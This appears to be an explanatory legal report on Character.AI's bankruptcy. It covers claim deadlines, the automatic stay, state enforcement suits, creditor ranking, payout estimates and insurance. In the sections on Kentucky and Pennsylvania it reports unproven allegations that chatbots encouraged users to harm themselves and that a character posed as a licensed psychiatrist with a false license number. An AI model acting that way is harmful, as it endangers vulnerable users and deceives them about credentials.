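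The bankruptcy court's deadline for filing proofs of claim, called the bar date, is separate from the state time limits for suing. A 15-year-old with five years left under state law can still lose any share of the company's money by missing the bar date, unless the judge accepts a late claim. Parents could easily overlook the difference. Gibbs Mura's answer to whether there is a deadline explains state time limits but does not mention a bar date. It is unclear whether Judge Shannon has set one yet.

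### Who would try an injury claim

Bankruptcy judges decide most disputes over what a debtor owes. Injury and death claims are an exception under three provisions of Title 28 of the United States Code, which governs the federal courts.

Under section 157(b)(2)(B), a bankruptcy judge cannot alone set the amount of an injury or death claim for the purpose of paying it, because that is not a "core" matter. The judge can still estimate such claims for other purposes, including a vote on a plan. Section 157(b)(5) sends the trial to a federal district court, either in the district where the bankruptcy is pending or in the one where the claim arose, and the district court in Delaware chooses between them. Section 1411 preserves any right to a jury that the family would have had without the bankruptcy. This is an advantage over other creditors, who usually give up a jury on disputes about their claims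 when they file a proof of claim.

The Delaware district court could keep the California family's trial or send it to the district where the claim arose. It is unclear whether that is the Northern District of California, where the family sued, or the district where the child lived and used the app. Courts have also read the statute to let them leave a case where it began.

A family can lose its right to a trial in district court by failing to ask for one. In *Stern v. Marshall* (2011), a man filed a defamation claim in another person's bankruptcy and went along with the bankruptcy court's handling of it. He later objected that only a district court could try the claim, but the Supreme Court held that he had objected too late. Lawyers for an injured child therefore have good reason to raise the point as soon as they file a proof of claim.

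The statute does not define "personal injury tort", so it is unclear whether every claim against a chatbot company counts as one. The statute names wrongful-death claims explicitly, and self-harm involves physical injury on any definition. Claims for depression or dependency without physical injury are less certain to qualify, because some courts require bodily harm while others also accept emotional harm. Consumer-protection claims are even less certain. In *In re Ice Cream Liquidation* (2002), a Connecticut bankruptcy court treated sexual harassment claims as personal injury torts. A child who alleges sexual exploitation by a chatbot could cite that ruling, though it does not bind a court in Delaware.

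Even a family that wins a jury verdict might not receive the full award. The verdict would set how much the company owes, but apart from any insurance payment, the family would share the estate's money with the other unsecured creditors.

### The family cases since 12 October

The stay takes effect without a court order, but a debtor normally files a notice of bankruptcy in each lawsuit to inform the judge. Judges tend to act on these notices quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York stayed a suit against Lovo, an AI voice company, after the company gave notice of a Chapter 7 filing. The order halted the case less than three weeks before a hearing on Lovo's request to dismiss it.

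No published account of the California suit mentions a notice of bankruptcy, an order staying the case or a motion to sever the claims against Character Technologies. The company has probably filed a notice, which is routine and attracts little coverage. It is less clear whether the claims against Google and the founders are moving ahead or waiting for the bankruptcy.

In the five settled cases, the only known event is the final dismissal of Garcia's suit in October. If the Florida court entered the dismissal after the bankruptcy petition, doing so probably did not breach the stay, because an agreed dismissal ends a claim against the debtor and takes nothing from the estate. Matthew Bergman, whose firm represented the five families, declined to comment on the bankruptcy, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

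The stay does not prevent anyone from taking part in the bankruptcy case, and at least one child has done so. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the minor A.D. filed a statement on the proposed auction rules on 29 October through a guardian ad litem, an adult who represents a child's interests in court. Children who sue in federal court often act through such a guardian, so A.D. may already have a lawsuit, though it is unclear which. Lawyers for Nicole Spense had sent the company informal comments on the same rules a few days earlier.

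No public report describes a motion for relief from stay by either of them or by any family. Their comments concerned the sale. An earlier draft of the auction order would have treated a creditor's failure to object as "consent" to the sale. The company removed that paragraph after a hearing on 30 October, so a family that did not know about the auction has not consented to the sale by failing to object.

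## Why state enforcement cases can continue

Kentucky and the Pennsylvania medical board did not have to stop their cases when Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code frees a government from most of the automatic stay when it enforces its "police and regulatory power". This police power exception covers far more than policing, and the congressional committee reports on the 1978 Code mention fraud, consumer protection, safety and environmental law.

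A state that qualifies can start or continue a lawsuit, demand evidence from the debtor, and win and enforce an injunction. It can also ask the court to set the amount of a penalty. But it cannot collect the penalty from the debtor, because the exception does not cover enforcing a money judgment. The state has to file a proof of claim and wait with the other creditors.

Courts apply this limit strictly. In *SEC v. Brennan* (2000), the Securities and Exchange Commission won a judgment against a stock promoter, who then filed for bankruptcy. The Commission asked a court to order him to bring assets back from an offshore trust. The federal appeals court in New York held that the stay barred such an order because the order was meant to help the Commission collect its judgment.

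### The tests courts use

A government can also be an ordinary creditor. If a company rents an office from a state and stops paying, the stay applies to the state's suit for the rent because the suit protects only the state's budget. Courts use two overlapping tests to distinguish such suits from law enforcement. Under the pecuniary purpose test, they ask whether the government is mainly protecting its own financial interest in the debtor's property. Under the public policy test, they ask whether it is mainly protecting the public or settling the rights of particular private parties. A state can pass both tests while asking for money, since penalties are a normal way to enforce the law.

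The Third Circuit used both tests in *In re Nortel Networks* (2011), which concerned British proceedings to make a bankrupt telecoms company support a pension scheme. The court held that the stay applied because the main aim of the proceedings was to get money for the scheme.

The Third Circuit's leading decision on injunctions is *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984). Pennsylvania found that a coal company was breaking environmental law at its surface mines. The company agreed to repair the land but went bankrupt before doing so. The state then obtained an order from the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania requiring the repairs. The bankruptcy court ruled that the state had breached the stay, because the repairs would use money that could otherwise have gone to creditors.

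The Third Circuit reversed that ruling. It reasoned that almost every order to obey the law costs money to follow, so the exception would mean little if cost alone turned an order into a money judgment. A money judgment normally specifies a definite sum that one party owes another. The court also considered whether the order would compensate for past harm or prevent future harm, and the repairs were meant to prevent future harm. *Penn Terra* binds Judge Shannon in Delaware, and it favors any state that wants Character.AI made safer, even at the estate's expense.

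A debtor cannot avoid the exception by arguing that the state's case is weak. In *Board of Governors v. MCorp* (1991), a bankrupt bank holding company argued that a court should check whether its regulator was acting lawfully before applying the exception. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it would require bankruptcy courts to review every enforcement case against a debtor.

### Kentucky's claims against the company

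The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains five counts, most of which clearly fall within the exception. The table covers only the claims against Character Technologies.

| Count | What Kentucky wants | Can it go on? | How any money would rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Unfair and deceptive practices | Injunction, restitution, penalties | Yes, though the company could contest restitution | Restitution with general unsecured claims; penalties behind them in Chapter 7 |
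| II. Unfair use of children's data | Injunction, restitution, penalties | Yes, with the same doubt about restitution | As for Count I |
| III. Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act | Declaration and injunction | Yes | No money sought |
| IV. Other state privacy protections | Injunction and penalties | Yes | Penalties behind general unsecured claims in Chapter 7 |
| V. Unjust enrichment | Surrender of profits | Probably, but this count is the most open to challenge | Depends on who would receive the money |

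The requests for injunctions are the easiest part of the case to continue. Kentucky wants to stop the company from misleading the public about safety and from collecting children's data without proper consent. Both are the kind of future harm the Third Circuit had in mind in *Penn Terra*.

States can also pursue civil penalties, up to the point of collecting them. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, allowed this in *In re Commerce Oil* (1988), where Tennessee was penalizing a bankrupt oil company for water pollution. Kentucky asks for $2,000 for each willful violation of its consumer-protection law. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. At 10,000 violations, the penalties would be $20 million, well over a third of the winning bids in the auction.

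Restitution is harder to classify because it returns money to particular consumers. The company could cite *Chao v. Hospital Staffing Services* (2001), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the stay applied to a Labor Department suit connected with workers' unpaid wages because the suit served the workers' private rights more than the public interest. Kentucky could respond with *In re First Alliance Mortgage* (2001), in which a Ninth Circuit bankruptcy appellate panel let several states pursue restitution from a bankrupt lender under consumer-protection law. Kentucky probably has the better argument because it is suing over statements and practices that affected the general public, and restitution is only one of several remedies it seeks.

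In the unjust enrichment count, Kentucky seeks the money the company made from Kentucky children's data and from subscriptions allegedly sold through deception. Because this count doesn't seek an injunction, it looks more like an attempt to obtain money than the other counts do. Still, courts have often let regulators pursue wrongful profits during a bankruptcy because taking those profits discourages others from breaking the law, and even in *Brennan* the problem was the attempt to collect the money.

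The exception also affects where the case is heard. A party to a lawsuit connected with a bankruptcy can often move it from state to federal court, but 28 U.S.C. section 1452(a) excludes lawsuits that a government brings to enforce its police power. Character Technologies therefore cannot use the bankruptcy to move Kentucky's suit out of Judge Phillip Shepherd's court in Frankfort.

Kentucky's right to keep gathering evidence could indirectly help families. Its lawyers based part of the complaint on internal documents that the company had marked confidential, and they blacked out those passages in the public version. A trial could make some of that material public while the families' own demands for evidence against the company are on hold, although a protective order could still keep much of it secret.

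### The claims against the founders

Kentucky does not need the police power exception to pursue Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, because neither has filed for bankruptcy. If it wins a money judgment against them, it can collect without going through the Delaware court. They are therefore important to Kentucky's chances of being paid, particularly since the state did not sue Google.

The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that both men directed or took part in the company's practices and personally wrote much of its language model. The state must prove the men's own responsibility, which a judgment against the company would not automatically establish.

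A bankruptcy judge can sometimes pause a state's case when the automatic stay does not. In 2019 the judge in the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, used section 105(a) to halt the states' suits against the company and its owners, the Sackler family. A federal district court upheld the pause in 2020. But Purdue faced thousands of suits and was negotiating a settlement meant to resolve nearly all of them. Character Technologies would have more trouble showing that one consumer-protection suit and one licensing case threatened its bankruptcy case.

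### Pennsylvania's licensing case

Pennsylvania's case fits the exception even better than Kentucky's. The medical board filed it in the Commonwealth Court, which had ordered the mine repairs in *Penn Terra*, and named only Character Technologies as a defendant. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator talked to a character called "Emilie", which claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by 17 April.

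The board describes its case as one "to restrain the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". Under the state's Medical Practice Act, the board can obtain an injunction without showing that anyone was individually injured. The case therefore does not depend on any private person's rights and should satisfy the public policy test. It should also satisfy the pecuniary purpose test, because an order to stop a character from claiming a medical license brings the state no money.

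Other courts have treated professional licensing the same way. In 2004, the federal appeals court in Boston let Massachusetts continue a disciplinary case against a bankrupt real-estate broker, even though complaints from private customers had prompted it (*In re McMullen*).

On the merits, the company can argue that a fictional character's statements are not the practice of medicine, or that the user who wrote the character is responsible for them. The Commonwealth Court would have to decide those points, and the bankruptcy does not affect either argument.

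### How a state's money claim ranks

A state that wins money from Character Technologies has no general right to be paid before injured families. Restitution that compensates consumers for their losses would ordinarily be a general unsecured claim, as the families' claims would be.

In a Chapter 7 liquidation, section 726(a)(4) allows fines and penalties for conduct before the bankruptcy to be paid only after general unsecured creditors have been paid in full, except to the extent that they compensate the claimant for an actual financial loss. The same provision covers punitive damages, so part of a family's claim could also rank behind those creditors.

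The ranking of a state's penalty claim can greatly affect what other creditors receive. Suppose the estate has $30 million for unsecured creditors who are owed $60 million, and a state has a $20 million penalty claim. If the penalty ranks behind the other claims, those creditors receive 50 cents on the dollar and the state receives nothing. If it ranks equally, everyone receives 37.5 cents on the dollar, so a creditor owed $1 million receives $375,000 instead of $500,000. These figures are invented because nobody yet knows how much the estate will have to distribute.

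Section 726(a)(4) does not apply directly in Chapter 11. In *United States v. Noland* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy judge cannot use general fairness powers to demote penalty claims as a category. Later that year, it applied the same reasoning to a Chapter 11 case, *United States v. Reorganized CF&I Fabricators*. A liquidating plan for Character Technologies could therefore treat penalties better than Chapter 7 would.

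Under section 1129(a)(7), each creditor who votes against such a plan must receive at least as much as it would in a Chapter 7 liquidation. A family could use this rule to stop a large state penalty from reducing its payment below the Chapter 7 amount. States can also agree to rank their penalties behind victims' claims, and an attorney general who sued to protect children would have good reason to do so.

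The profits that Kentucky seeks under Count V could be treated as compensation or as a penalty, depending on who receives them. In its complaint, Kentucky asks that the company return them "to the Commonwealth or as otherwise directed by the Court". Kentucky could argue that money returned to consumers who had paid for subscriptions was compensation, while other creditors could argue that money sent to the state treasury was a penalty.

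### The deadline for government claims

Governments have longer than most creditors to file a proof of claim. Section 502(b)(9) gives them 180 days from the start of the case, until Saturday 10 April 2027. Because that is a weekend, the usual rule for counting time would move the deadline to Monday 12 April. The court can allow more time.

Kentucky does not need to finish its lawsuit by then, because it can file an estimate of what the company owes and amend it after a judgment. A state that has not sued can also file a claim for penalties or restitution, but it would have to prove the violations if the company or another creditor objected. A state that wants only an order governing future conduct generally does not need to file a claim.

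The deadline could delay payments to families, since nobody can calculate each creditor's share without knowing the total claims. Whoever administers the money will probably wait until after April or hold back a reserve for the states.

### Obeying state law during the bankruptcy

Character Technologies must keep obeying state law while it is in bankruptcy. Under 28 U.S.C. section 959(b), a debtor in possession must manage its property according to the valid laws of the state where the property is located. Where an app is "located" is unclear, but the company would gain little from arguing that the app is located only in California, because the Bankruptcy Code does not generally exempt it from the consumer laws of other states where it does business.

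If characters continued to pose as licensed doctors after 12 October, a state could bring a new case over that conduct. Penalties for violations during the bankruptcy might also rank much higher than older ones, because they might count as costs of running the bankrupt business, which are paid before general unsecured claims. In *In re N.P. Mining* (1992), the federal appeals court in Atlanta gave that priority to civil penalties for breaches of mining law. The Third Circuit refused it for a criminal fine in *In re Tri-State Clinical Laboratories* (1999). It is unclear how Judge Shannon would treat a civil penalty against Character Technologies.

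### What an injunction is worth after the sale

An injunction is Kentucky's strongest remedy against the company, but it may lose much of its value within weeks. The state wants to stop the defendants from deceiving or harming people through the "creation, design, promotion, and distribution of Character.AI" in Kentucky. If the sale closes, Character Technologies will no longer run the platform, and the founders have not run it since 2024. An injunction against only these defendants would not bind the new operator, which would still have to follow state law.

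In its complaint, Kentucky anticipates part of this problem by asking the court to bind the company's "successors" and "assigns" too. But the Supreme Court explained in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945) that these words do not automatically bind everyone who later buys a business. A court must look at the buyer's relationship with the original defendant, including whether the two are working together to evade the order. No court had issued an injunction in Kentucky's case by the time of the auction, so there was no reported order that could bind a buyer.

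The buyer is even less likely to inherit an injunction if the judge approves the sale free and clear, as Character Technologies has asked. Such approval may protect the buyer from some consequences of the seller's past, but it does not permit the buyer to mislead parents or misuse children's data after it takes over. Kentucky could sue the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, over the buyer's own conduct, and the automatic stay would not protect it, but the state would have to start over with new evidence.

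An injunction aimed at the models would have had more effect than one aimed at the company's advertising. Jones describes a 2022 Federal Trade Commission case in which WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy children's data and any models built from it. Under *Penn Terra*, the cost of destroying a model would not by itself turn such an order into a money judgment. But Kentucky's complaint does not specifically ask for this remedy, and the models are among the assets going to the buyer.

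States can get faster protection by having conditions written into the sale. According to an American Bankruptcy Institute article, several states agreed not to oppose the sale of the genetic-testing company 23andMe in return for safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data. Character Technologies' standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states had requested, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The court could still impose conditions when it approves the sale.

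A judgment against a company with no platform could still influence other cases. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Courts therefore have little experience applying consumer-protection law to chatbots. A ruling on whether Character.AI's design was unfair or its safety claims were deceptive would help other states decide what they can prove against other chatbot companies.

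### What Kentucky and Pennsylvania have done since October

On 8 October, four days before the bankruptcy petition, Kentucky alleged in a new filing in its case that Character.AI chatbots had sometimes encouraged users to harm or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The allegations remain unproven.

Since the petition, both states' reported activity has been in Delaware. Bot Mutiny reported that Kentucky and Pennsylvania signed the coalition's 14 October notice, with help from bankruptcy lawyers at the National Association of Attorneys General. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the states wanted to make sure that Character.AI "remains accountable" (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*). Oregon had not sued the company, but the police power exception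 would also let it start a case now. In November, Kentucky and Pennsylvania were among the states that Giella listed as opposing the sale of user data.

No ruling has been reported in either state's lawsuit since 12 October, nor has any request by Character Technologies for a court to halt them. The company may settle the cases or stop defending them once it has sold the platform. Pennsylvania attached a notice to its petition warning that, if the company did not respond, the case "may proceed without you". If the company stopped defending the cases, an injunction would cost the estate little, but a penalty in Kentucky could become a large claim. The other creditors therefore have an interest in someone continuing to contest the Kentucky case, even after the company has stopped running the app.

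## How an injury claim is valued and paid

A family that wants money from Character Technologies itself has to file a proof of claim, even if it has already sued. The standard form is a few pages long and has no filing fee. A parent or guardian can fill it out for a child. A family without a verdict can give an estimate or write that the amount is unknown.

Some suppliers don't have to file a claim. Under section 1111(a) of the Bankruptcy Code, a debt that the company lists in its schedules counts as a filed claim unless the company marks it as disputed, contingent or unliquidated (without a fixed amount). Debtors usually mark injury claims in at least one of these ways, so families generally have to file.

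The register of claims is normally public, so evidence such as a child's medical records or private chats could be exposed. On its claim form for another bankruptcy, the claims agent Angeion Group tells claimants to black out dates of birth and the names of minor children, including in attachments. A family can also ask the judge to seal sensitive documents.

### The bar date

In a Chapter 11 case the judge sets the bar date by order, and no published account of this case gives one. Creditors may have little time to file claims. In another company's bankruptcy, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York issued its order on 21 May 2025 and gave most creditors until 14 July, a little under eight weeks. If Judge Shannon issued an order on 8 December 2026 and allowed the same time, families would have until the end of January 2027.

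A creditor who was required to file a claim and missed the deadline normally cannot vote on a plan or share in the money. But the debtor must first give proper notice. It must send notice directly to creditors it knows about, but a newspaper advertisement can be enough for the others.

In *Chemetron v. Jones* (1995), people who had lived near or visited a contaminated site in Ohio filed claims years after the company's deadline for bankruptcy claims (the bar date). The Third Circuit held that they were unknown creditors because the company could not have identified them through a reasonable search of its own records.

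Families who had sued Character Technologies or complained to it in writing would be known creditors under that test. It is less clear whether a child who only had an account would be one. The company may have the child's email address, but that does not show that the child was hurt. If the company's safety systems had flagged the child's chats, the family could argue that it should have known about the harm.

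A judge can also accept a late claim if the creditor's neglect was excusable. In *Pioneer Investment Services v. Brunswick* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed claims filed 20 days late, partly because the court notice had mentioned the deadline in an obscure place. The judge weighs the length of the delay, the reason for it, the harm to others in the case and the creditor's good faith. A family that files before creditors are paid therefore has a much better chance than one that files afterward. Conversion to Chapter 7 would also normally open a new period for filing claims.

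### Objections and estimates

A claim is "allowed" when the court accepts it as a debt that the estate owes. Under section 502(a), this happens automatically unless someone objects. Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025) notes that a debtor can contest a claim's validity or its amount. Other creditors can object too, since every claim that fails leaves more money for the rest. In a Chapter 7 case, the trustee often makes the objections. Judge Mastando's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* concerns a trustee's request to strike out the first claim on the register for Noble Talents, a New York company.

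Under the Third Circuit's decision in *In re Allegheny International* (1992), a properly completed claim counts as initial evidence of the debt. An objector must then produce evidence against at least one essential part of the claim. If the objector does so, the creditor has to prove the claim in the ordinary way. In Character.AI's case, an objector could dispute that the app caused a child's injury or argue that the state's deadline for suing had passed.

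A family can have a federal district court set the amount of an injury claim, but some bankruptcy courts have held that they can reject such a claim themselves if it fails as a matter of law. Claims that depend on strict product liability face this risk because the law is unsettled on whether a chatbot is a product. A bankruptcy judge who decided that a chatbot is not a product could reject such a claim before a jury heard it.

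Because trials can take years, Section 502(c) requires the court to estimate an uncertain claim when waiting for an exact figure would unduly delay the bankruptcy. For an injury claim, Judge Shannon could use an estimate to count the family's vote or decide how much money to hold back, but not to set the amount the family finally receives.

The method a judge uses to value a claim can completely change the result. In *Bittner v. Borne Chemical* (1982), a business dispute, a bankruptcy judge valued a group of shareholders' claims at zero because they would probably lose in state court. The Third Circuit held that the judge did not have to multiply the amount of the claims by the chance of winning, as the shareholders wanted. Their method would value a $5 million claim with a 30 percent chance of success at $1.5 million instead of zero.

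Courts have also estimated the total value of a whole group of injury claims. In 1987, a federal district court in Virginia put the total for everyone injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, at $2.475 billion. The manufacturer, A.H. Robins, had to provide a fund of that size, and individual women then claimed against it. A group estimate would make sense for Character Technologies only if many more families came forward.

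An administrator can hold back money for disputed claims, called a reserve, and pay other creditors while the families' cases continue. If the reserve is too small, a family that later wins a large verdict may not be paid in full, because the administrator may have already paid out the rest. A family may therefore need to contest the estimate used to set the reserve, even though that estimate does not formally limit its claim.

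The administrator and the family may well agree on the claim's value instead of going to trial. A trial costs both sides money, and neither gains much from a long dispute over a claim that the estate will pay only in part.

### Who collects first

Allowance establishes how much the company owes a family, but the amount the estate can pay the family depends on the creditors who must be paid first. The table shows the usual order of payment, with possible examples from this case.

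| Order | Type of creditor | Possible examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secured creditors, up to the value of their collateral | A lender, if there is one |
| 2 | Administrative creditors (costs of the bankruptcy) | Lawyers, bankers, computing suppliers for bills since 12 October |
| 3 | Other priority creditors | Employees, for recent wages up to $17,150 each; tax authorities; customers who prepaid, up to $3,800 each |
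| 4 | General unsecured creditors | Injured families, suppliers with older bills |
| 5 | In Chapter 7, creditors with late claims, then those with penalty claims | A family that ignored the bar date; a state seeking fines |
| 6 | Shareholders | Venture capital investors |

Section 507(a)(10) of the Bankruptcy Code gives priority to one group of injury victims. People injured by a drunk driver rank ahead of general unsecured creditors if the driver goes bankrupt. People injured by a product have no equivalent priority, so the parents of a child who died rank equally with other general unsecured creditors, such as a company that rented processors to Character.AI.

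Shareholders receive nothing until every creditor is paid in full. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 in a round led by the venture capital firm a16z. If those investors hold ordinary or preferred shares, they rank behind the families.

The date of an injury can matter more than how serious it was. In *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), the person running a bankrupt business negligently caused a fire that spread to the neighbors' property. The Supreme Court treated the neighbors' losses as a cost of the bankruptcy. By the same reasoning, a child whom Character.AI injured after 12 October 2026 could have an administrative claim. The estate would have to pay that claim in full, if it had enough money, before paying anything to children injured earlier. Administrative claims can also have their own deadline, as they do on Angeion's form.

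### What a family might receive

The percentage that general unsecured creditors receive is known as the dividend:

**dividend = (sale money − higher-ranking costs) ÷ total general unsecured claims**

The sale money is the best-documented part of this sum. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports the cash part of the winning bid for the platform as $24.7 million. Disney bid another $20 million for a license and other assets, for a total of $44.7 million.

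The example assumes that higher-ranking costs take $19.7 million, which leaves $25 million for general unsecured creditors, and that suppliers and other creditors without injury claims are owed $50 million. The total of all injury claims is the least certain figure, so the table uses three possible totals.

| Injury claims (assumed) | Total unsecured claims | Dividend | Payment on a $5 million claim |
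|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 million | 50% | $2.5 million |
| $25 million | $75 million | 33% | $1.67 million |
| $100 million | $150 million | 17% | $0.83 million |

In the first row, the $5 million claim would have to belong to a supplier. In the other two rows, it belongs to a family and is included in the injury total. The families as a group would receive about $8.3 million if their claims came to $25 million, and $16.7 million if they came to $100 million, but each family would receive half as much in the second case. A lawyer working for a percentage would take part of each family's payment. If the fee were one third, the family in the middle row would keep about $1.1 million.

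These payments would probably arrive in stages. Suppose the administrator reserves money for $25 million of injury claims and pays the other creditors 33 percent, but the families eventually prove only $10 million. Total claims would fall to $60 million and the dividend would rise to about 42 percent. The administrator would pay the families at that rate and send the other creditors a second payment.

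### What could change the sum

Disney has already paid part of its $20 million bid, so the sale may bring in less new cash at closing than the amounts bid. *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character Technologies keeps $5.5 million of Disney's money whoever wins. The states calculated that any rival bid above about $15.2 million would have left the estate better off. Their figure is consistent with Disney's $20 million minus the $5.5 million, plus the $700,000 break-up fee Disney would have received if it lost.

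If the company had spent the $5.5 million before the closing, the cash from both sales would be $39.2 million. With the other assumptions unchanged, the dividends would fall to 39, 26 and 13 percent, and the family in the middle row would receive $1.3 million. If the money was still in the bank, the original figures would still apply. In an earlier article, Rijo put Disney's payments at $7.5 million by 13 October. It is unclear why the two amounts differ, though the larger one may include payments for something other than the license.

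The break-up fee should not reduce the families' share. Rijo reports that the company kept the fee in the final auction rules, but it was meant to compensate Disney if it lost the auction, and Disney won.

The assumed $19.7 million of costs could easily be too low. The company was losing $8 to 9 million a month in August. At that rate, it would lose $21 to 24 million between the petition and 31 December, when it expects to close the sales, and lawyers' and bankers' fees could add to that. But 66 of its 86 employees had left for Disney, according to Rijo, which should have cut the wage bill. Any losses the company covered from existing cash would also not come out of the sale money. In the middle row, each extra $1 million of costs would reduce the payment on a $5 million claim by about $67,000.

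A secured loan could have a larger effect. It is unclear whether the company had one before the petition or borrowed afterward. Lenders to a bankrupt company usually demand collateral or repayment ahead of most other creditors. If Character Technologies owed such a lender $10 million, the dividend in the middle row would fall from 33 to 20 percent.

The assumed $50 million of other debt is also uncertain. Law360 reported an early total of more than $50 million, which may include debts of different ranks and may count disputed injury claims as zero. Google may also be a creditor, and its claim could then compete with the families' claims for the same money.

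The platform sale could reduce the other debt. The News International reports that the buyer is taking over 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure. Under section 365(b), a buyer can take over a contract only after someone pays its overdue bills or promises to pay them promptly. These suppliers could therefore receive everything they are owed while the families receive a fraction. The families would still benefit, because the suppliers would no longer share the remaining money. The buyer's bid includes more than $7 million in non-cash value, some of which may be a promise to pay these bills.

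The estate could also raise money by suing anyone it has legal claims against. The proposed order for Disney's purchase would approve releases, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. The states objected to releases that the company had given Disney and its own former chief executive before the bankruptcy. If the company had good claims against either, a valid release would remove a possible source of payment for the families.

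### Settlement money that the company had not paid

The families who settled in January have an advantage over families still suing, because they agreed on an amount. If Character Technologies promised a settling family $2 million and had paid nothing by 12 October, the family would have a general unsecured claim for $2 million, without needing an estimate or a trial. But at a 33 percent dividend, it would receive only about $667,000.

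Such a family might prefer to return to its original lawsuit, which could be worth more than the settlement. Whether the family can do so depends on when its release of the claims took effect. If that was at signing, the family would normally be limited to the agreed sum. If it was only on payment, the family could argue that it still had the original claim, but it would then have to prove that the company caused the injury.

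The settlements also covered Google and the two founders. If the defendants agreed to be jointly responsible for the full amount, a family could seek from Google whatever Character Technologies failed to pay. If each defendant promised a separate sum, the family would lose whatever the company failed to pay of its own share. It is unclear which arrangement the parties chose.

Settlements for injured children often provide an annuity, a contract under which a life insurer makes regular payments over many years. If Character Technologies had bought an annuity for a child before the bankruptcy, the child would usually collect from the insurer and would not have to wait for payment from the bankruptcy estate.

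### Settlement money paid shortly before the bankruptcy

A family that had been paid could still have to return the money. Under section 547, the estate can recover certain payments that a debtor made to creditors in the 90 days before its petition, even if the creditors did nothing wrong. Lawyers call such a payment a preference because it lets one creditor do better than others of the same rank.

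In this case, the 90-day period began on 14 July 2026. The estate would have to show that the company used its own property to pay an existing debt while it was insolvent, and that the family received more than it would have in a Chapter 7 liquidation. The law presumes that the company was insolvent during those 90 days. The Chapter 7 test is also easy to meet whenever general unsecured creditors will not be paid in full.

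Suppose the company paid a family $1 million in August. If the estate recovered the payment, the family would have a general unsecured claim for the same amount under section 502(h). At a 33 percent dividend, the family would receive about $333,000. If it refused to repay the money after a court ordered it to, section 502(d) would block any other claim it had against the estate.

The main defenses are poorly suited to settlements. A creditor can keep a payment made in the ordinary course of business, but a settlement over a child's death or injury would be hard to describe that way. A creditor can also keep a payment to the extent that it gave the debtor new value in return. Many courts have held that dropping a lawsuit does not count as new value, because it brings no new money, goods or services into the estate.

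A family would have a much stronger defense if Google or an insurer had supplied the money, because the payment would not have reduced what Character Technologies could pay its other creditors. Payments made before 14 July are also outside the 90-day period. But the parties were still completing at least one settlement in the spring, so some of the money could have arrived during the summer.

No published report describes an attempt to recover settlement money from a family. The estate can normally sue for up to two years after the bankruptcy petition, in this case until October 2028. Whoever controls the right to sue could decide that taking money from a bereaved family is not worth the cost or the publicity. Disney's winning bid includes "certain Company claims", according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, but it is unclear whether these include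 any preference claims.

### Insurance

Liability insurance could pay a family far more than its dividend from the bankruptcy. A company of this size would normally have some, but it is unclear which policies Character Technologies bought, how much they cover, or whether the January settlements used them up.

Courts generally treat a debtor's insurance policy as property of the bankruptcy estate, but often not the money paid under it. In *In re Edgeworth* (1993), a deceased patient's family wanted to sue a bankrupt doctor to collect from his malpractice insurer. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, allowed the suit. The doctor had no right to keep the insurer's money himself, so his other creditors had no claim to it.

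The same court took a different view in *In re OGA Charters* (2018), after a bus crash killed nine people and injured more than 40. The bus company had a $5 million policy, and the first victims to settle would have used all of it. The court held that the insurance money belonged to the estate because the victims' claims exceeded the policy limit, which allowed the bankruptcy court to divide it among all the victims. Neither decision binds Judge Shannon, but a similar problem could arise here if many families claimed under one small policy.

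Suppose a family wins $5 million and an insurer has to pay $3 million of it, leaving the family with a $2 million claim against the estate. In the original example with $25 million of injury claims, the family would receive about $0.7 million from the estate and $3.7 million in all, more than twice what it would get without insurance. Other creditors would receive slightly more because the family's claim against the estate would be smaller.

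The wording of the policy could prevent insurance from paying a claim. An "occurrence" policy covers injuries that happened while it was in force, even if the family sues later. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims made during the policy period or a set time afterward. If the company stopped renewing a claims-made policy after selling the platform, families who had not yet come forward could lose coverage. They would also have to check whether filing a proof of claim was enough to notify the insurer.

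Legal fees can also reduce the insurance money available to a family, since many policies count defense costs toward the limit. An insurer might also refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing or sexual abuse, which policies commonly exclude. Proving that the company acted deliberately could therefore make it harder for a family to collect insurance, even though it might increase a jury's award. Partly for this reason, families often plead negligence alongside more serious accusations.

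A company's bankruptcy does not always free its insurer from paying claims. California, for example, requires liability policies for bodily injury to state that the insured's insolvency does not release the insurer. A family that wins a judgment against the insured company there can sue the insurer directly, up to the policy limit. While the bankruptcy case is open, the family would still need relief from the stay to obtain that judgment.

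### How the case could end

Troutman Pepper Locke identifies a liquidating plan and a structured dismissal as the two ways out of Chapter 11 after a company has sold substantially all its assets. Conversion to Chapter 7 is also possible.

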